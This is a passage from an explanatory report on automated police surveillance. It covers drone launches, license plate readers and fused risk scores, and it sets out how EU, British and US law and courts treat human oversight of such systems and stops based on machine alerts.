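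For the car stop, a department would have to show how often its fused alerts are right and how often officers notice the wrong ones. A promise that "an officer always makes the final decision" would not count as evidence. This would be a change for most of the departments described so far, which have published at most how often their tools led to an arrest or how quickly a drone arrived.

Green's skepticism about human checks is somewhat too broad for police work. Much of the evidence comes from courts and experiments with predictions about people, where the reviewer has no quick way to find the right answer. But an officer can check a license plate reading by comparing the photograph with the car. Green also acknowledges that better designs may help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. An analyst could type in the plate before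 the software displayed its reading, and the system could flag any difference.

The argument applies much better to fused scores, because an officer can't tell by looking at a car whether it has a 2% or an 18% chance of being linked to a crime. A department should test both these scores and the human check on them before anyone relies on either. Public review also has weaknesses, because a city council may lack the expertise to question a vendor, and a majority may approve surveillance that mostly affects a minority. Review before adoption also can't cancel a wrong alert once the system is in use, so a department would need working human checks as well.

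### Speed, intrusion and biased discretion

The most obvious objection to requiring approval is that seconds can matter when someone has been shot. Omaha's pilots can launch a drone within about 20 seconds of an alert, so launching automatically would save at most about 20 seconds there. Even so, earlier video could help medics find the victim or see whether the scene is safe.

The case for automation is stronger when no pilot is available, for example at night in a small department, because the alternative may be no flight at all. A department could keep most of the speed and some of the control by launching the drone at once with its camera off or pointed at the horizon, and having a person decide during the flight whether it should film. This would still require someone to be on duty, and people below might not know or believe that the camera was off.

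A different objection is that a drone may be less intrusive than an officer. It can't search or shoot anyone, and Las Vegas's count of calls cleared by drones suggests some flights replace visits by officers. Requiring a difficult approval process for the drone but none for the patrol car could therefore lead to more armed encounters.

This objection holds only when the drone replaces an officer. If police send a drone to a call that would otherwise have received no response, they add surveillance. The drone may also film people in nearby yards who had nothing to do with the call, which an officer at the front door would not do. A department could test whether its drones replace officers by counting how many officer visits the flights prevent and how many flights go to calls that officers would have ignored. It would be reasonable to make approval easier for flights that clearly avoid an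 armed response.

The third objection is that human discretion is often the problem. A person who can refuse alerts can refuse them selectively, as in the earlier example where officers dismissed more of the false alerts from the neighborhood they trusted. In *Discretionless Policing*, Joh (2007) considered a future with much less room for such choices. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Joh predicted that automated roads might one day report traffic violations themselves. If a road reports every speeding car, an officer no longer chooses which speeding driver to pull over, and an ordinary violation may not require a roadside stop.

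In a later paper, *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) is less optimistic about what happens when departments adopt automation. Joh doubts that officers simply do what a machine suggests. They may use it in ways its designers did not expect, which can solve problems or create new ones. Discretion can then move to another step instead of disappearing. For example, officers might choose which alerts to answer, or search for a plate because they already distrust the driver.

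Joh (2022), in *Reckless Automation in Policing*, writes that many of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States try out new technology on communities that police already watch heavily, sometimes without those communities' knowledge. Mistakes can lead to stops and arrests. Joh calls this experimentation reckless in the criminal-law sense, meaning that someone consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

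Joh suggests thinking of such projects as experiments on people. Medical researchers generally need informed consent and approval from an ethics board, but the federal rules exclude data collected for criminal investigations. The comparison isn't meant literally, and consent would hardly work for a street camera or for someone fleeing a shooting, but it shifts attention from whether the machine is fair to who bears the risk while police find out. Los Angeles police themselves used the medical term "dosage" for the time officers spent in places chosen by predictive software.

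Joh's earlier idea and later criticism are compatible because they concern different tasks. Speeding has a clear definition, a sensor can measure it directly, and a city can apply the rule to everyone who passes. Software that looks for "suspicious" cars has to predict something it can't observe, often from records of earlier police choices. Automation is a promising way to reduce bias in speed enforcement, provided the city doesn't put all its cameras in one neighborhood, but using it to identify suspicious cars may only hide the bias inside a score.

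### What police and community representatives accepted

People who live with these systems may draw the limits differently from philosophers and lawyers. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) held a one-day workshop in Britain with 15 members of the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. Mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI, focusing on racial bias. They rated each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk and wrote down the conditions they would attach.

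The participants were open to most of the uses. The study counts three as rejected, but only individual risk assessment, which predicts who will commit another crime, met with general opposition. All four groups that rated it considered it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, not only to biased data, and some suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending. Groups were split on the other two uses, with three of five rejecting AI advice on whether to continue an investigation and two of five rejecting predictions of who would become a victim.

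All three groups that rated live facial recognition chose medium risk, a better result than its reputation might suggest. But they wanted police to use it only for seriously harmful crimes, not for offenses such as using cannabis. They also wanted human oversight, checks for bias in the watchlist, and openness about where police used it and with what results. The groups gave predictive maps of crime hot spots the same rating. They accepted using the maps to plan where to send resources, but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as a success.

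Participants consistently preferred tools that inform a person's judgment to tools that might displace it, but they did not consider a human in the loop sufficient. When discussing AI in police recruitment, they complained that people proposed this safeguard without explaining how it would work. On automatic transcription, one group asked, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" The same question applies to fused alerts, because a department that automates them to save labor may not have budgeted for careful review.

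The 13 uses did not include drones, plate readers or sensor fusion. A risk score for passing drivers seems closer to the profiling that participants rejected than to a search for named people on a watchlist, but participants might have judged it differently if asked. Their conditions also depend on continued testing. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused live facial recognition because a study had found that it was more likely to recognize wanted people if they were Black.

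The workshop is better evidence of how people reason about these tools than of what the public would accept. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mostly through a police program on racial equality, so people who refuse to work with the police were largely absent. They warn against citing the results as community approval or applying the ratings to other countries. Most British officers don't carry guns, and participants might have accepted less risk of a false match if the officer making the stop had been armed.

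## Does the law require a person to decide?

The law usually leaves it to a person to decide whether to arrest someone, and often whether to stop them, but it rarely requires a person to approve watching them. The main exceptions concern live facial recognition and covert surveillance. European, British and American rules differ in how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Some of the most detailed EU rules do not apply yet.

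### Decisions made solely by software

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers the personal data that police and prosecutors use. Under *Article 11 Automated individual decision-making* (2020), member states must prohibit a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. National law can permit such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

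An arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect, and a stop at least significantly affects the driver. It is less clear whether watching someone "significantly affects" them, because the directive doesn't define the phrase. A drone that films someone for ten seconds on its way to a call probably doesn't meet the standard, but software that follows someone's car for a month might, even if the driver never finds out.

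The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap. In Roermond, officers chose which flagged cars to stop, so police could argue that Article 11 didn't apply. EU data protection regulators have tried to narrow the same gap in a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under their 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who automatically stopped every flagged car would fail that test, but one who checked each car first would probably pass, even with no way to tell whether the profile was right.

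### Can a score be the decision?

A court ruling about credit scores may matter more for police than the guidelines do. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

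The GDPR rule has three conditions, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site: there must be a decision about an individual, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The hard question was whether a score counts as a decision. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in "almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that legal protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Under the order, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, a score is an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

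The reasoning could also apply to police. Article 11 uses nearly the same concepts, and an officer who receives the words "linked to shooting" cannot explain how the software made the link, just as a bank employee cannot explain SCHUFA's formula. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 security case about profiling with air passenger data, the court also required a person to review each hit individually and ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human involvement.

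But the court has not applied SCHUFA to Article 11, and police could make a good argument that their officers decide independently. Banks nearly always followed the score, whereas operators in London rejected 16 of 42 facial recognition matches. Nobody knows how often officers in Roermond followed a hit. A police force that wanted to make this argument would therefore need to record the hits its officers chose not to act on, as well as the stops they made.

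The "draws strongly" test is also a poor guide to how much harm the software does, because it measures how much people depend on it. A score that officers ignore half the time would probably not count as a decision, even if it was usually wrong and still caused hundreds of unjustified stops. A more accurate score that officers nearly always followed would be more likely to count.

### What the AI Act bans

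The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates the software more directly. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The act's introductory text lists nationality, place of residence and type of car among the characteristics that shouldn't be enough for such a prediction. These resemble Roermond's rules about Romanian plates and white rental cars. If a score used only those inputs, the ban would probably apply. If it also used a record that the car was stolen, which is a verifiable fact about a crime, police might argue that the score no longer rests solely on profiling, even when most of its points come from the profile.

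The ban also concerns predictions about people, so it generally doesn't apply to software that predicts where crime will happen. Such software could keep sending patrols to the same neighborhood without making a prediction about anyone who lives there.

Article 5 is much stricter about live facial recognition and does cover the decision to watch. Police may use real-time biometric identification in public only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must permit it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorize each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. No one may rely solely on the result to make a decision with an adverse legal effect.

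A permanent watchlist like Project NOLA's in New Orleans would be very hard to justify under these rules. But the rules apply only to biometric data, such as a person's face or way of walking. Police can use software that tracks a person by their car or red jacket without a judge's approval, and it can reveal much the same movements.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act's general oversight rule applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes several police uses. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

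Article 14 is closer to meaningful human control than the "solely automated" test is, because it addresses what the overseer knows and can do. But it doesn't require a person to approve each action. A drone could launch automatically and still comply if someone could watch the flight and halt it, as long as that oversight was enough for the risk involved.

Compliance will also depend on how authorities test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A warning about automation bias at the top of the screen could satisfy a checklist. An experiment would count how many false alerts operators caught. Baltimore County's gun detection system might well have passed a checklist, since three people reviewed the alert and could cancel it, but a test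 that tracked the alert through to the police response would have exposed the problem.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the explanatory text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and automatic logs may be a sufficient record of both checks.

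The second check could remove many errors if the reviewers made different mistakes. In the London trials, operators approved about 47% of the wrong matches. Two people who erred independently at that rate would both approve only about 22% of them. If the same faces fooled both people, they would still approve about 47%.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A waiver might make sense in the search for an abducted child, when seconds matter. But the article doesn't limit the exception to emergencies, so a waiver could also cover the search for someone wanted over an old theft, when police could usually wait for a second opinion.

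Police forces that use AI are "deployers" under the act and have their own duties. They must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems, and the assessment must cover how human oversight will work. The public may see little of this because high-risk police systems are exempt from many of the transparency requirements, as Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out.

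### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review confirms that the delay includes law enforcement systems.

| Rule | When it applies to police |
|---|---|
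| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Now, through national law |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Limits on real-time biometric identification | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Article 14 oversight, the two-person check and deployer duties, for new high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems already on the market by then | By August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

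The rule in the last row gives police and vendors a reason to hurry. If a vendor first sells a product in November 2027, the later deadline covers that type and model, including copies sold later. A police force could apparently buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

The amendment also weakened a training duty that was already in force. Police must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. But the amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if other data isn't enough and they follow strict safeguards. A force could use this to compare false alerts between ethnic groups, though it isn't required to.

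### Does the AI Act cover fusion without biometrics?

A system that combines plate readings, gunshot alerts and police records can be high-risk even if it doesn't recognize faces. Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that profiles people while police detect or investigate crimes. It also includes AI that police use to assess a person's risk of offending, unless Article 5 bans that use. Under EU law, profiling includes evaluating someone's behavior, location or movements. The route alert and records alert in the earlier example would probably qualify, since the software scores a car to learn something about its driver.

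The same list covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, and AI that dispatches emergency first response services, including police, or sets priorities for dispatching them. Fairfax County's software, which picks out emergency calls suitable for a drone, would fit this description if a European force used it. Software that launches the drone automatically might fit too, but it is uncertain whether an unarmed drone with a camera counts as a "first response service" or only gathers information for one.

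Some fusion falls outside these categories. Software that displays camera feeds on a map doesn't profile anyone, and neither does a program that finds every white van in an hour of footage, at least until police connect a van with a person. The boundary is unsettled, and in July 2026 the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

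The act's definition of AI creates another gap because it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Roermond's points system seems to have been close to this kind of software, and so is a rule that launches a drone whenever a gunshot sensor raises an alert. The software that classifies the sound may be AI even if the rule that launches the drone is not. A police force could therefore avoid the act by replacing a learned model with a crude list of points, although Article 11 of the directive would still apply because it covers automated processing of any kind.

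### Bridges and the British rules

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act doesn't bind its police. The leading case there is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to live facial recognition cameras that police had used near him in Cardiff. The cameras compared passing faces with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match.

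The *Options assessment* from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, accurately reports the court's ruling that common law powers and a patchwork of other rules give police a legal basis for facial recognition. But Bridges won the appeal. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not find the use of the cameras disproportionate.

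*Bridges* is important because it concerned the decision to watch people. Although nobody had arrested Bridges, the court treated scanning a face as an interference with privacy that needed clear legal limits. South Wales Police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted. The court didn't accept that this check answered the question about bias, partly because people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

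*Bridges* may not help someone whose car a drone follows. The court gave weight to the fact that facial recognition automatically processes sensitive biometric data about many people of no interest to police. Plate readers also collect data on many uninvolved people, but a plate number is less sensitive than a face. A lawyer could argue that months of fused plate records reveal at least as much as a face scan, but the court didn't decide that.

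The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British rules on automated decisions, including those for police. A decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. This makes it harder for police to count an officer clicking "approve" as human involvement. But the act is more permissive than the EU directive about decisions that count as automated. Police can generally make a significant automated decision if they tell the person, let them respond or contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data need the person's explicit consent or a legal basis.

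Police can withhold those safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Reconsidering later could work for an automatic watchlist entry, which an officer can delete the next morning, but it works badly for a stop because the driver has already been stopped by then.

For surveillance that doesn't use biometrics, an older British law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, comes closest to requiring a person's approval. A senior officer must normally authorize covert surveillance that is part of a specific investigation and likely to reveal private information. The rule doesn't cover cameras that police use openly or immediate responses to events. Sending a drone to a gunshot would usually count as an immediate response, but secretly following a car for a week because the system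 gave it a high score would probably need authorization.

### The planned British framework

The government wants clearer rules. The Home Office's consultation paper of December 2025 acknowledged that the current rules are a "patchwork" of common law and legislation on data protection and human rights. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that facial recognition spread through police forces without any specific legislation governing it.

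On November 4, 2026, the government promised a new law on police facial recognition, a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to test their tools independently for bias, and could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people may be present in an area.

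That last limit concerns the decision to watch, but it may be less strict than it sounds. The same announcement cites as a success the use of facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, 7 of whom police arrested for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops (92%) led to no such arrest, even if every match was correct. Checking on registered offenders may be legitimate, but it differs from looking for wanted people. Parliament would need to decide whether a correct match is enough reason to stop someone who is not wanted.

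It is also unclear whether the framework will cover fusion. The consultation asked about "inferential" and object recognition tools as well as biometrics, according to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the law to cover any police tool that monitors, profiles or infers information about people, whatever technology it uses. That would include a risk score for cars. The government's answer, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), refers to "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", which may or may not include such a score.

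William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said the government had yet to explain how it would measure necessity and proportionality, or what "meaningful oversight" would involve in practice. He expects facial recognition to move into drones and body-worn cameras, and considers it essential that Parliament can add other technologies later.

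None of this was law by late November 2026. The government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when Webster commented on November 17. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened a broader inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Federal guidance and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. The closest equivalent is an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterward, and provide trained people and suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. As under the SCHUFA test, software can qualify even if a person formally makes the decision.

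The memorandum binds federal agencies, such as the FBI, but not city police, even when both search the same vendor's license plate database. Federal agencies can waive its requirements in some cases. For local departments, the main national limit is the Constitution, which courts apply mostly to stops, searches and arrests.

States have filled part of the gap, mainly for facial recognition. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses facial recognition for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. Colorado has similar rules. Maryland bars police from using a face match as the only basis for probable cause. This protects people from arrest on a match alone but does less for people whom police stop but don't arrest.

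Washington's law also generally requires police to get a warrant before using facial recognition to identify people in real time or track their movements over time, except in an emergency or, with a court order, to find a missing person. A judge therefore has to approve the surveillance before it starts, as in the EU. Like the EU's law, Washington's doesn't apply to tracking a car.

Under a law Virginia passed in 2025, a plate reader alert is not by itself reasonable suspicion for a stop. Before stopping a car, an officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's other identifying features match the information in the database. Confirming the match would catch a misread plate but not an outdated entry, because the plate on the car would still match the one on the list.

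### One drone and one car

Suppose a gunshot sensor raises an alert and software launches a drone with its camera on. No person approves the flight, though a pilot can recall the drone. That night, software also gives a passing car a high risk score based on its route and police records, and an officer reads the alert and stops the car.

| Rules | The drone's launch | The car's score and the stop |
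|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 11 | Probably not covered, since the launch isn't a decision about a particular person | Covered if the officer's role is a formality, or if courts extend SCHUFA to police |
| EU AI Act | May need human oversight from December 2027, but not approval of each flight | Banned if the score rests solely on profiling; otherwise probably high-risk |
| British law | No general duty to have a person approve it | Safeguards apply if the officer had no meaningful involvement |
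| US federal AI guidance | Doesn't bind city police | Doesn't bind city police |
| US state law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

The drone could legally take off without a person's approval under most of these rules. Florida, where Miami Beach has tested automatic launches, is stricter than most. Its law bars police from gathering information with drones unless an exception applies, such as reasonable suspicion that swift action is needed to prevent imminent danger to life. An officer's request for backup might meet that standard. It is less clear whether a gunshot alert does, when police confirm only a minority of such alerts, or whether a launch rule written months earlier can satisfy the requirement for reasonable suspicion.

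If the drone then starts following a driver who is leaving the scene, European data protection law on automated decisions could apply, because the software has now singled out a person. Whether it protects the driver would depend on whether being followed counts as a significant effect. None of the rules in the table clearly requires a pilot to approve the switch from checking a noise to surveillance of a person.

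The car gets more legal protection because an officer stops it, but much of that protection concerns the officer's role rather than the score. Virginia's law is unusual because it also limits the purposes plate readers can be used for, and scoring every passing car does not appear among them. A state that copied only Virginia's confirmation rule would achieve much less. In the earlier example, most double alerts pointed to the wrong car even when the readers had read every plate correctly, so an officer could confirm each plate as the law required and most of the stops would still be mistakes.

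## What do courts do about machine alerts and mistaken stops?

The main constitutional limit on American police surveillance is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Stopping a driver is a seizure, so an officer needs at least reasonable suspicion. Police need a legal justification for watching a driver only if a court considers it a "search", which usually means that it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Searching for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant from a judge, with exceptions for emergencies.

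### When tracking becomes a search

The older rule favors the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to follow a car, and the Supreme Court held that drivers can't expect privacy in their movements on public roads. But the Court left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance might need a different rule.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace anyone's past movements. The court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

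Three years later, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia, applied *Carpenter* to a surveillance plane in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The plane photographed most of Baltimore about once a second during the day. Each person was only a dot, and analysts lost the dots at night. The court still ruled, 8 to 7, that looking at the data was a search, because analysts could work out who a dot was from where it started and ended its day. The case is the most useful precedent on sensor fusion because the court also considered what police could learn by combining the images with street cameras, plate readers and gunshot alerts.

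In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the bank, and received about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to count, reasoning that even brief monitoring can reveal a great deal and that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on police collecting a minimum amount of data.

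The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will not help Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith.

### License plate readers after *Chatrie*

Plate readers are the closest test of whether the phone rulings apply to police sensors, and most courts have said the rulings don't apply to them. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld the use of 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, because they did not capture all of anyone's movements. But the judge warned that such cameras could violate people's rights in the future, according to WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026). The drivers who sued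 have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which has to follow its own Baltimore ruling.

The main exception is *United States v. Kyle*, decided in Oklahoma on October 1, 2026. A Tulsa County deputy noticed a car with a California plate and looked it up in Flock's database. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) reports that the deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as reasons for the search before seeing any violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month. The deputy then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, asked about the trips, searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

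Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, quotes Hill's point that the Supreme Court protects cell phone location records even though phones also move through public places in plain view. Hill accepted that license plate data are less detailed than phone data, but objected that police could catalog anyone's movements and use the data later for any purpose.

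*Kyle* may not last. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, note that Hill separately found the deputy had improperly prolonged the traffic stop. A higher court could uphold the result on that ground without ruling on plate readers. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. According to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Lewis said a court must rule on what Flock can do now and not speculate about its future capabilities.

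The first federal appeals court ruling since *Chatrie* came on December 7, 2026. Two drivers had challenged the cameras along Illinois expressways, which recorded more than 141 million plates in one month of 2024. In *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, Chief Judge Brennan (2026) held for a three-judge panel that the system, as the drivers described it, was not a search. The panel reasoned that the cameras stand at fixed points on expressways and don't follow drivers to private places, according to excerpts published by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

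| Ruling | What police collected or obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Months of cell tower records | Yes |
| Baltimore plane, 2021 | Daytime aerial images of most of the city | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | Plate records from 176 cameras | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | About two hours of phone location data | Yes |
| *Kyle*, October 2026 | A month of plate records from several states | Yes |
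| Alabama, November 2026 | Plate records of a suspect's car | No |
| *Scholl*, December 2026 | Expressway plate records, at the point of collection | No |

*Scholl* covers only the collection of plate records, because the trial court had found that the drivers had no standing to challenge police searches of the database. To challenge a search, a person usually needs to show that police looked them up, and most people never find out. The panel also left open whether a denser network, cameras on residential streets, longer storage or access to a nationwide database would change the result. Flock's network already has some of these features. Illinois law limits searches to certain serious crimes and road safety, so a deputy there could not lawfully have looked up a car merely because it came from California.

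Tokson (2026) wrote in November, in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, that recent cases indicated plate readers were unconstitutional. That conclusion looks premature after *Scholl*. The amount of location data involved so far also helps the police's case. Kyle's car appeared in the database about twice a day, whereas the cell tower records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 locations a day and Google's Location History about 720.

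But the number of sightings doesn't measure what fusion adds. Two sightings a day may not reveal much, but police who combine them with a drone video, an emergency call and a parking record may be able to tell where the driver lives and whom they visit. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, makes a similar argument in the Norfolk appeal. If courts examine each sensor separately, a city could get surveillance close to that of the Baltimore plane by combining sensors whose individual use no judge considers a search.

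### Video analytics and the case for open observation

In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, Ferguson argues that software that analyzes footage from a city's cameras already conducts searches. He says the old cases about privacy in public don't settle the question, because they concerned officers looking at things, while the software identifies every object in view and matches it against stored patterns. He also argues that *Carpenter* and *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, require courts to treat this kind of mass tracking as a search.

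The first step is partly convincing, but a computer "search" isn't necessarily a constitutional one. A camera that counts bicycles also matches patterns, but police learn nothing about anyone's life from it. The second step is stronger when an analyst uses the software to trace one person back across dozens of cameras, because the resulting record resembles the phone records in *Carpenter*. It is weaker for an alert about movement in an empty park, which requires no history of the person. Ferguson would prefer that legislators write the rules, and limits the argument to video analytics rather than whole crime centers.

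The opposing view is that people have no right to keep secret what they show to everyone. Drivers have to display a plate, any passerby can read it, and an officer could write it down from the roadside. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) describes the company's records as separate observations at fixed places, not continuous tracking. Justice Alito made a related argument in the *Chatrie* dissent, stressing that the data covered a short period around a public place and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google.

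This view is persuasive for a single sighting or a drone that follows a fleeing car for ten minutes, but much less so for a month of sightings. Passersby could in theory have seen every trip, but nobody could have combined those observations of a person who was not yet under suspicion.

Police could still use a method that courts classified as a search. They could follow a car right after a shooting, for example, because courts allow warrantless searches in emergencies. They would mainly need a judge's approval to look through someone's past movements. States can also set stricter rules. In 2024, a county court in Oklahoma suppressed plate reader evidence because state law prohibited the technology, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024).

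### Can an alert justify a stop?

A computer record can justify a stop if it supports an ordinary inference. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran the plate of a pickup truck, learned that its owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court approved the stop, 8 to 1, because people usually drive their own cars and the deputy knew of nothing to suggest that someone else was driving this one. If the owner had been in their sixties and the driver had looked about 25, the deputy might not have had grounds for the stop.

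Justice Kagan agreed with the result, but the kind of record mattered to her. Kansas mostly revokes licenses for serious or repeated driving offenses, which suggests that the owner might ignore the law again. She would have seen the case differently if the owner had lost the license for something like unpaid parking tickets. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, feared that the decision would let police replace suspicion of a particular person with a statistical profile. That objection applies better to the Roermond points system than to Glover, whom police stopped because of his own record.

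*Glover* assumes that the record belongs to the right vehicle. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) arose from a 2009 stop in which a plate reader misread one digit on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen GMC truck. The officers in the car with the reader could not read the plate clearly in the dark, but they radioed the hit to other officers. A sergeant pulled up behind Green at a red light and did not check the whole plate. Police then ordered Green out at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

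The trial judge ruled for the city, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable, because an unconfirmed hit does not automatically amount to reasonable suspicion. The Constitution tolerates reasonable mistakes, so a misread plate doesn't make every resulting stop illegal. Here the mistake was easy to catch, and each group of officers could assume that the other had caught it.

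Gunshot alerts have a different weakness, because they identify a place instead of a car. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped the only car leaving the scene of an alert. The Seventh Circuit upheld the stop but relied on 911 calls, the late hour, the short time since the alert and the absence of other traffic. It doubted that a ShotSpotter alert would justify a stop by itself.

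Courts may admit evidence that police find because of a database error. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighboring county's database still listed a warrant that the county had withdrawn five months earlier. A clerk discovered the error within about 15 minutes, but by then officers had searched Herring and found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence because the mistake was isolated and merely negligent.

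In *Herring*, the court suggested that it would rule differently if police had been reckless in maintaining the system or had known that its errors were widespread. This gives departments an incentive not to measure how often their alerts are wrong, because without that data a defendant will have trouble proving that the errors are systemic. A court could weaken that incentive by treating a refusal to measure errors as evidence of recklessness, but *Herring* doesn't clearly require this.

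### Explaining a fused score in court

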